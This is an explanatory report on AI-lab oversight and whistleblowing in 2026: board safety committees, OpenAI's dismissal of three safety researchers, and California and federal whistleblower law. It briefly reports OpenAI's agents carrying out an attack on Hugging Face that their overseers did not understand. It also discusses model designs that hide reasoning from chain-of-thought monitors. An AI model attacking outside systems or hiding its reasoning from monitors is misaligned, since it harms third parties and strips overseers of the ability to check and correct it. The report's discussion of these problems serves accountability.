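It isn't clear that the letter existed in the form Reuters described, because the sources on both sides are anonymous and no text has been published. Researchers may have written to directors about something less dramatic, or given a letter to someone who did not pass it on. Even if the report is accurate, the letter was about what a model could do, not how well OpenAI protected it. Toner gives a full explanation of Altman's removal based on his dealings with the board, so there is little reason to think the letter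 caused it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, notes that the committee's original members included Altman and several senior employees, among them the head of security. If an employee had complained to the committee about management, some of the people receiving the complaint would have been managers. By September, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

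The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has, in effect, a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
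- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all meetings of the company's board, and receives the safety and security information that board receives.
- The nonprofit can call on the company's staff and resources when it reasonably needs them, and its own board settles any disagreement about what it needs.

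Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and caused other delays by asking for more information. He said it met no resistance. Not every AI company's board has a similar record, although the reasons for the delays are not public.

The weak point is that the committee may never learn of a warning. Kolter is entitled to information that reaches the company's directors, but he has no automatic right to see an engineer's warning that executives never pass on. The committee could ask to speak to the engineer if it knew about her, but OpenAI's reporting policy gives her no direct way to contact it.

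Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee OpenAI. It also asked whether OpenAI had told the committee about the failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said. The company reports that even the leaders handling the July incident did not understand what its agents had been doing, so directors probably did not either.

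Critics also doubt the board's independence. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Employees worried about safety now have at least one director who shares some of their concerns.

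OpenAI's directors would also find it harder than SolarWinds' directors to defend weak security as a business decision. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who received the engineer's memo couldn't properly object that the repair would reduce profits too much. She could still argue that delaying work for the repair would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor get ahead, and a court might find that argument hard to reject. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues.

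California law may also make some warnings more serious for the board. OpenAI can face penalties if it breaks the safety framework it published to comply with the state's AI law, SB 53. Directors who received a memo showing such a breach would learn of a possible violation of law. That kind of warning is much closer to those in successful *Caremark* cases than a warning that security is too weak.

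Contact with directors does not by itself give an employee permission to share information with anyone else, because a director may favour a project without having approved each document the employee sends out. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026, they wrote to the committee. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that Mikita Balesni had talked to "board members and the C-suite" about his work with outside organisations, and understood that senior people supported it. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

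### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has both a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust above its executives. The trustees hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust both receive the full version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, so they can compare its security goals with what executives later report.

Under Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy, an employee's report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president if it concerns that officer. The president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board, so a report about the officer reaches a director. But she is also an executive and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so this is a poor route for complaints about the company's leadership.

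An employee who wanted to go further could write to a non-executive director or a trustee. The published rules describe neither route, and a trustee is a less certain choice because the trust is legally separate from the company. The trust's access to one confidential document doesn't necessarily authorise its members to receive others. Trustees also can't order a security fix. Their main power is over who sits on the board, which would be useful if directors had ignored a series of warnings but is far too slow for a weakness that a thief could exploit immediately.

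## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026, about a week after security officers investigating a leak asked to look at their personal phones. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers deny giving company secrets to anyone outside, and believe they lost their jobs because they pressed OpenAI on safety. The company has not said publicly what its investigators found.

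Aschenbrenner had warned that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's secrets, while the three researchers were mostly worried that people were losing the ability to see how AI models reason. To argue about that, they had to discuss how the models are built, which OpenAI guards closely, and some of the people they wanted to talk to worked outside OpenAI.

### The dispute over readable reasoning

OpenAI introduced *reasoning models* in late 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it has to write more to think for longer, and people can read what it writes. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, called this a "happy coincidence" in the Wall Street Journal's account of the dismissals, which Hindustan Times reprinted.

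In 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model do more calculation before each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change of this kind at OpenAI. The change seems to make the company's models more capable, but people may find it harder to tell what a model is trying to do.

All three researchers had worked on this problem before the dispute. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve their ability to monitor the chain of thought. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI therefore knew Balesni and Korbak's views when it hired them.

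In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel of about two dozen people, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's scratchpad. Balesni says that colleagues saw the text and that he discussed it with one of OpenAI's directors and one of its top executives.

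Balesni also gave Greenblatt the proposal. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it. Associated Press (2026) quotes a letter in which the three researchers describe Balesni's job as "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable.

If this is right, Balesni was more careful than Aschenbrenner, who never claimed that anyone had approved his sharing a document with outsiders. But OpenAI may have approved the conversation without approving the document, and Balesni does not say that anyone else checked what he had removed. A proposal from inside OpenAI to avoid a particular design might also suggest that OpenAI was using that design. Greenblatt had already written his own proposal, though, so he didn't need Balesni to tell him that such designs were possible.

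### Korbak's work with METR

OpenAI gave Korbak the job of talking to outsiders. When it let the evaluator METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, he became, by his account, OpenAI's main technical point of contact with METR. METR hired Greenblatt, who had publicly called for an investigation, as a contractor to help it read the agents' logs.

People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, which suggests that his managers still trusted him then.

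Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack, which was an approved channel, and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI could not see. The Journal does not explain why he used both. He may have used Signal just out of habit, since people who work on AI safety often use it.

Greenblatt's two roles also made mistakes easy. He could discuss the attack with Korbak as METR's contractor, but on his proposal about model design he was an outsider, except where OpenAI had cleared Balesni to talk to him. The two subjects overlap because investigators used the agents' chain of thought to work out what the agents had done. A conversation about why some of that chain of thought was hard to read could have moved from a permitted subject to a secret one within a few messages.

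### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but hid more of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, though he too was concerned about companies racing to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak, so it evidently thought something in the report was worth protecting.

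OpenAI's global security investigations team then called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats between the two of them. The team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically after a fixed time.

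Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI leaders cited their use of disappearing messages when dismissing them. Wang has reported a different reason for her own dismissal, and the Journal does not report that she used the feature. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes disappearing messages in "their" chats, as if all three had used them.

Disappearing messages are poor evidence of a leak, because neither an investigator nor the employee can show whether the deleted messages contained secrets. OpenAI still had a legitimate objection, since a company that lets staff talk to outsiders about its systems will want a record of what they said. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". They do protect a conversation if somebody later steals or hacks the phone. They also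 hide it from the employer, but an employee may use them for security without thinking much about that.

Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in The Information's article and told the Journal he never shares such information with reporters. Redwood and METR, which has since hired him, both said they take confidentiality seriously.

His denial covers what he told journalists but doesn't address whether an OpenAI employee told him something confidential, which OpenAI would regard as a leak even if he never repeated it. But the three researchers say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

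### The dates of the phone checks and the dismissals

The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October but gives no source for the date. The Journal broke the story that day. According to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*, the Journal's first report said that OpenAI had "recently" told employees about the dismissals, so they happened no later than 1 October and may have happened earlier.

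Korbak wrote on 8 October that he had lost his job "last week", and OpenAI used the same words the next day. If both meant the calendar week, the dismissals took place between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October. The Journal later reported that OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. If those meetings were on 1 October, OpenAI had only a few hours to inform its staff before the news became public, which is possible, but the word "recently" fits a slightly earlier day better.

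The Journal places the phone checks in September, a week before the dismissals. That dates them to between about 21 and 24 September, about three weeks after The Information's article.

OpenAI's leaders must have had the researchers' letter by 7 October, because a research leader discussed it in a memo to staff that day. The Indian Express dates the letter to 8 October, which is when the researchers posted it on X.

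### What OpenAI told each researcher

OpenAI gave none of the three researchers a written explanation, so the second column of this table lists the reasons they remember from conversations.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the sole reason |
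| Balesni | He spoke too much to third-party safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, and had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | The same as for Korbak |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access and failed to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The company had no problem with the access itself |

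Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had given no details of what he had said or done, and no reason apart from his communication with METR. He later told the Journal about the unsanctioned channels, and he and Balesni both said leaders had cited disappearing messages. These accounts can be consistent, since Greenblatt was working for METR. But the complaint about disappearing messages was a detail of what Korbak had done, so his first post made OpenAI's explanation sound less specific than it was.

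Balesni took the complaint that he talked too much to safety organisations as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He may be right, but OpenAI might have meant only that he went beyond what it had authorised. The company said that the researchers "mishandled" information but has not said whether anyone received it, so either reading is possible.

Wang's case is harder to understand. She says OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She told the Journal that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, nearly a year before her dismissal. IT did not remove it, she could not do so herself, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove her access, and did not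 share the contents with anyone.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. That appears to contradict the reason Wang says she heard, that she had *repeatedly* accessed the executive's email. It also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's first public statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which said the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. By 9 October, the company mentioned only handling.

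There are several ways to reconcile these statements. The spokeswoman may have used "access" to mean permission to open the inbox, while investigators may have objected to what Wang did with that permission. They may have believed she read or used more than the one email. OpenAI could also have misread a log in which an app's routine checks of the shared inbox looked like repeated access. Or Wang may have misunderstood what OpenAI told her. Her account should be fairly easy to check, because the company's records ought to include her requests to IT and her message to the executive.

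In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. By Wang's account, she opened the wrong email and admitted it within minutes. If she has left out nothing important, that seems to qualify, so either OpenAI found something worse or it did not apply its own standard.

The early reports were also misleading about Wang. People familiar with the matter told the Journal on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with a safety organisation, but the reason Wang gives for being dismissed does not involve an outside organisation.

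### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's replies

The three addressed their letter to members of OpenAI's board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and the Mission Advisory Council. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time". They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not believe they had exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders.

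Following "the working norms of the time" is a weaker defence than following the written rules. Colleagues may all have used Signal even though the policy required something else, and an employer can start enforcing a policy without warning. That would be harsh, but it would not make OpenAI's statement about "clear policies" false.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its safety staff keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

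OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations. In the 7 October memo, a research leader told staff that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had violated.

OpenAI publicly answered the researchers' letter on Friday 9 October, the day after they posted it (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). In the full statement, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they did not think a public back-and-forth would resolve anything.

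OpenAI later made the accusation sound more serious but gave no more specifics. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India, an Indian newspaper, quotes the company as having found a "pattern of misconduct". These statements describe the three as a group, so readers can't tell whether each broke several rules or OpenAI was adding up separate complaints against different people.

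An employer can have good reasons to say so little publicly. If the three did reveal a secret, OpenAI could hardly describe it without revealing it again, and a detailed accusation might lead to a defamation suit. But neither reason would prevent OpenAI from telling each researcher privately, in writing, which policy it thought they had broken. Balesni publicly invited the company to do this and predicted that it wouldn't, because he considered the dismissals pretextual.

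thezvi points out another possible lesson from the Aschenbrenner case. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him quite explicitly why it was dismissing him, and his account of that conversation later embarrassed the company. An employer that remembers this may prefer to give vague reasons even when it has decent ones.

### Reported fear among remaining staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that employees would conclude they could be next "without being told why". She also said she was hearing that people inside OpenAI were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three. After the Journal's long article appeared, she said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

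This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI employees were not commenting on the dismissals. They may have been frightened, or they may not have known the facts, which is a common reason for keeping quiet about a colleague's dismissal.

Still, some fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted fairly. Those who remain know that it dismissed two people whose contact with outsiders was at least partly authorised, but they don't know what those two did wrong. Employees can protect themselves by speaking to outsiders less. Understanding AI adds that a company that had dismissed people for their criticism would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's assurances can't do much to calm anyone.

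The agreements that OpenAI announced with outside assessors in November partly meet the request for clear rules, because at least some of them specify which employees the assessors may talk to. This also leaves most employees with less freedom than Korbak and Balesni thought they had.

### The letter from Congress

On 1 October, before any of the researchers had spoken publicly, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers.

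Rep. Greg Casar was already in a dispute with OpenAI. In August he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), his office complained that both companies had supplied some information but not enough.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

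The lawmakers asked good questions but assumed part of the answer by describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". Wang gives a different reason for her dismissal, and Korbak and Balesni say that what they shared was not confidential.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any, and a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply. OpenAI answered Casar's August letter, so it may have answered this one privately. There are no reports that any of the three researchers has brought a legal claim. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce the investigators' findings, the records of Wang's requests to IT and any record of Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt.

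### Did they share secrets, and did their advocacy matter?

No public evidence shows that any of the three gave a secret to Greenblatt, METR or a journalist, and OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being The Information's source. But their denials don't prove that they kept every secret, since someone can reveal one without realising it, and Balesni and Korbak had each used an app that deletes messages. The breach outsiders can be most confident about is Korbak's use of Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak acknowledges using it, and OpenAI says it was not an approved channel.

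OpenAI's later dealings with METR are some evidence against the theory that Greenblatt was the leaker. METR had hired him by late October, and in November OpenAI announced an agreement that made METR one of its outside assessors. If OpenAI had firm proof that he had passed its secrets to the press, it would probably have hesitated to give his new employer more access. However, OpenAI may have insisted that he stay away from the work, or decided that public pressure left it little choice.

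Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The agreement also weakens that suspicion, because OpenAI did not pull back. But OpenAI signed it after weeks of criticism, so it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders wanted in September.

The case that advocacy mattered rests mainly on who the three were and when OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak had been raising concerns about monitoring for months and believes that this was the real reason. Balesni wanted companies to stop using a kind of design that OpenAI was reportedly already using, and he had taken the idea to a director. One commentator quoted by thezvi said the three had been central to the METR investigation, the push for a shared standard on monitoring, and the campaign to slow down AI development. If OpenAI's managers wanted fewer arguments about these subjects, dismissing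 these three would have helped more than dismissing almost anyone else.

However, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism from all three. While working at OpenAI, Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. Wang was best known for calling for slower AI development, which Altman endorsed in September. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition for such a slowdown in July. No report suggests that OpenAI dismissed the other signatories.

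OpenAI's tolerance of general criticism makes it unlikely that the company dismissed all three simply for holding alarming opinions. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would tolerate Balesni's project for long, because one researcher who tries to persuade competitors to rule out its newest design harms the company more than a petition with hundreds of names.

A genuine search for a leak could also have led to these dismissals without any plan to silence critics. Investigators who suspected Greenblatt would naturally start with the employees who talked to him most, and those employees talked to him because of their safety work. Once they found deleted messages, they may have stopped giving Korbak and Balesni the benefit of the doubt. This explanation fits Wang's dismissal less well, unless investigators found the email problem while looking into something else. OpenAI also questioned other employees,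 and it isn't known whether any of them had used Signal and kept their jobs.

Balesni has considered an explanation of this kind. In October he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Later that month he said that part of him wished the cause had just been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

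## Which security disclosures does the law protect?

US law best protects employees who tell a boss or a public official that an AI company has broken the law. It gives much less protection to those who warn that the company's security is lawful but inadequate, and very little to those who give an internal document to an outside researcher or a reporter. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has protected some warnings about catastrophic danger since January 2026 under its AI law, SB 53. A bill in Congress would directly protect warnings about the theft of AI models, but it has not passed.

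These laws limit what an employer may do to the employee. They don't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem she reports.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), an employer may not have a policy that stops an employee from reporting a violation to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, anyone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The employer also may not punish her for such a report.

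To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. She keeps the protection even if she turns out to be wrong. A notice from a state university, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists unsafe working conditions among the subjects an employee may report. That category would rarely help someone who warns about badly guarded model weights, because they seldom endanger the staff who work with them.

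The requirement that a disclosure concern a violation makes it hard for security warnings to qualify for protection. In 2023, when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo, hardly any law specified how well an AI company had to guard its models, and he has not said that he accused OpenAI of breaking a rule. Section 1102.5 therefore probably did not protect him, whoever received the memo.

Under subdivision (g), which FindLaw reproduces, the statute does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A detailed security warning may well contain trade secrets. A court might read the exemption narrowly, because otherwise a company could escape the law by calling evidence of its own wrongdoing a trade secret. But an employee can't count on that, so she has a legal reason as well as a practical one to leave such details out.

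*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a research group that studies law and AI, points out that section 1102.5 does not protect contractors. This matters because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests and evaluate their safety. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

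### What SB 53 made reportable

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. Other companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since then. Employees may not know whether their own company has, because developers often keep the amount of computing they use secret.

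California's SB 53 widened protection partly by giving companies new duties, since an employee who reports a breach of these duties is reporting a violation of law. According to the online copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

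A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Any employee, whatever her job, can report this under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believes the company has done either.

Weak security is therefore much easier to report if the company has promised something better. Suppose a large developer's framework requires a second person to approve every download of unreleased weights. An engineer who finds that 200 employees can download them without approval has good evidence of a violation. If the framework doesn't require approval, the same weakness may not be a violation, even though it is just as dangerous, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for guarding weights. The framework also doesn't have to cover the theft of architectures or training methods, which was half of what Aschenbrenner says he warned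 about.

An employee may also have trouble finding out what her company promised. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the redacted passages are likely to include the most specific security commitments. The company must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law does not entitle employees to read it.

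### Warnings about catastrophic danger

SB 53 also protects some warnings when the company has broken no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death, injury or the loss of property.

LawAI finds two reasonable readings of this definition. On the broad reading, everyone with some responsibility for information security qualifies, because theft of the weights could count as a loss of property. On the narrow reading, only members of a safety team qualify, or perhaps only those who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer who notices an unprotected server while doing other work would have a weak claim to protection on either reading.

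A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic:

- It must be foreseeable and material, and arise from the way the company develops, stores, uses or deploys a model.
- The possible harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count.
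- All of that harm must come from a single incident.
- In the incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

Employees who worry about theft can point to the word "stores" and argue that poor storage would let a terrorist steal a model and use it to make a biological weapon. Espionage is harder to bring under the definition. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and told it to attack a power grid, people would be directing the attack, so it would not meet the condition about human oversight. LawAI notes that attacks directed by people fall outside the definition however large they are. The military or commercial advantage a foreign government would gain from the theft isn't on the list either.

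The thresholds also require more precision than anyone working on a new technology can offer. LawAI observes that a warning about a danger of 49 deaths would apparently not be protected, and that a warning about harm to hundreds of people in separate incidents might not be either. LawAI found no precedent for the 50-death threshold. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of significant harm to even one person, even if no law was broken.

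SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, but a warning about that risk doesn't automatically qualify for protection. Even a specialist whose whole job is to prevent the theft of model weights has to show a catastrophic danger or a violation.

### Who may receive the report

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. SB 53's whistleblower provisions lack the trade secret exemption in section 1102.5, so they may better protect reports that contain technical details.

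The list protects an employee who reports a catastrophic danger, but not if she reports it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies report critical safety incidents there. She can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5. LawAI also doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, because the law doesn't define the term.

Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, so a reporter or a competitor can't get them with a records request. The Attorney General may pass them to other officials, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. LawAI criticises the state for not requiring its agencies to keep an employee's identity confidential.

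It is less clear what officials would do with a report. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An employee who reports an unprotected server may therefore keep her job without the server being secured.

### The anonymous channel and the directors

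A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

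This partly makes up for the lack of a direct route to the board in OpenAI's reporting policy. LawAI expects the quarterly reports to give directors an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That seems optimistic, because SB 53 doesn't specify whether directors receive the employee's own words or management's summary. Still, an executive who leaves a warning out altogether would now be breaking the law.

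The duty applies only to reports made through this channel. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring in 2026 did so by email, and these provisions would not have required the executives to show the emails to the board. An employee who wants directors to see a warning should use the formal channel even if she has already told an executive.

As with OpenAI's hotline, a report may reveal its author when few people could have written it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author. An employee needs only good faith to submit a report through the channel, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief.

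An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the company's treatment of her would frighten other covered employees. LawAI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, so a lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat to a company with billions in revenue.

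### Did the late amendments weaken SB 53?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected a company's contractors, directors and officers as well as all its employees. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, compared the versions and found that lawmakers narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. It reports that other changes cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, removed a reference to outside auditors, and limited the duty to report a theft to cases where somebody suffered physical harm.

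Groups that had supported the early drafts were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. The newsroom also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and let workers report hazards before anyone is hurt. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties too.

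Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that his group took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. But the final law protects disclosures only to public officials and people inside the company, so covering more employees wouldn't have allowed them to publish secrets. Contractors already see confidential material, and a narrower definition doesn't make them less likely to misuse it.

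It is unclear who asked for the changes. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his staff declined to name those involved. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress among those who objected. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the amendments, according to the analysis.

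The law protects some reports made before any harm occurs, although a table in a San Francisco Public Press article lists such reports as "not protected". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the law uses those incidents mainly to define which employees it covers. Those employees may report a *foreseeable* catastrophic risk, and any employee may report a violation before it hurts anyone. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. The critics' objections about contractors and the size of the harm are stronger.

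### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would fill the largest gap in the California rules by protecting employees who report weak security, without requiring them to prove a violation or predict a catastrophe.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines an "AI security vulnerability" as "any failure or lapse in security" that could allow someone, explicitly including foreign entities, to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. The definition covers systems that match or exceed the state of the art at the time, so a warning about an old and much weaker model might not qualify.

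Aschenbrenner's warning about stolen weights would have met this definition almost word for word. His warning about algorithmic secrets is a harder case, because the bill defines emerging technology as an "artificial system", and a training method is knowledge about how to build one. He could argue that a thief who has the method will soon have an equivalent system, but a company's lawyers would probably contest that.

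The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades without requiring employees to wait for a catastrophe. Using the Hugging Face attack as an example, they say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government.

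Under the bill, current and former employees and contractors could go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, their own supervisors, or anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe has the authority to act. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could win their job back and twice their lost pay. A company couldn't use an employment contract to make them give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

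The bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke into a system to collect evidence could lose its protection. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists, outside researchers or evaluators. AIWI supports the bill but wants a stronger version, noting that its protection extends no further than former employees and contractors, while best practice would protect a wider group.

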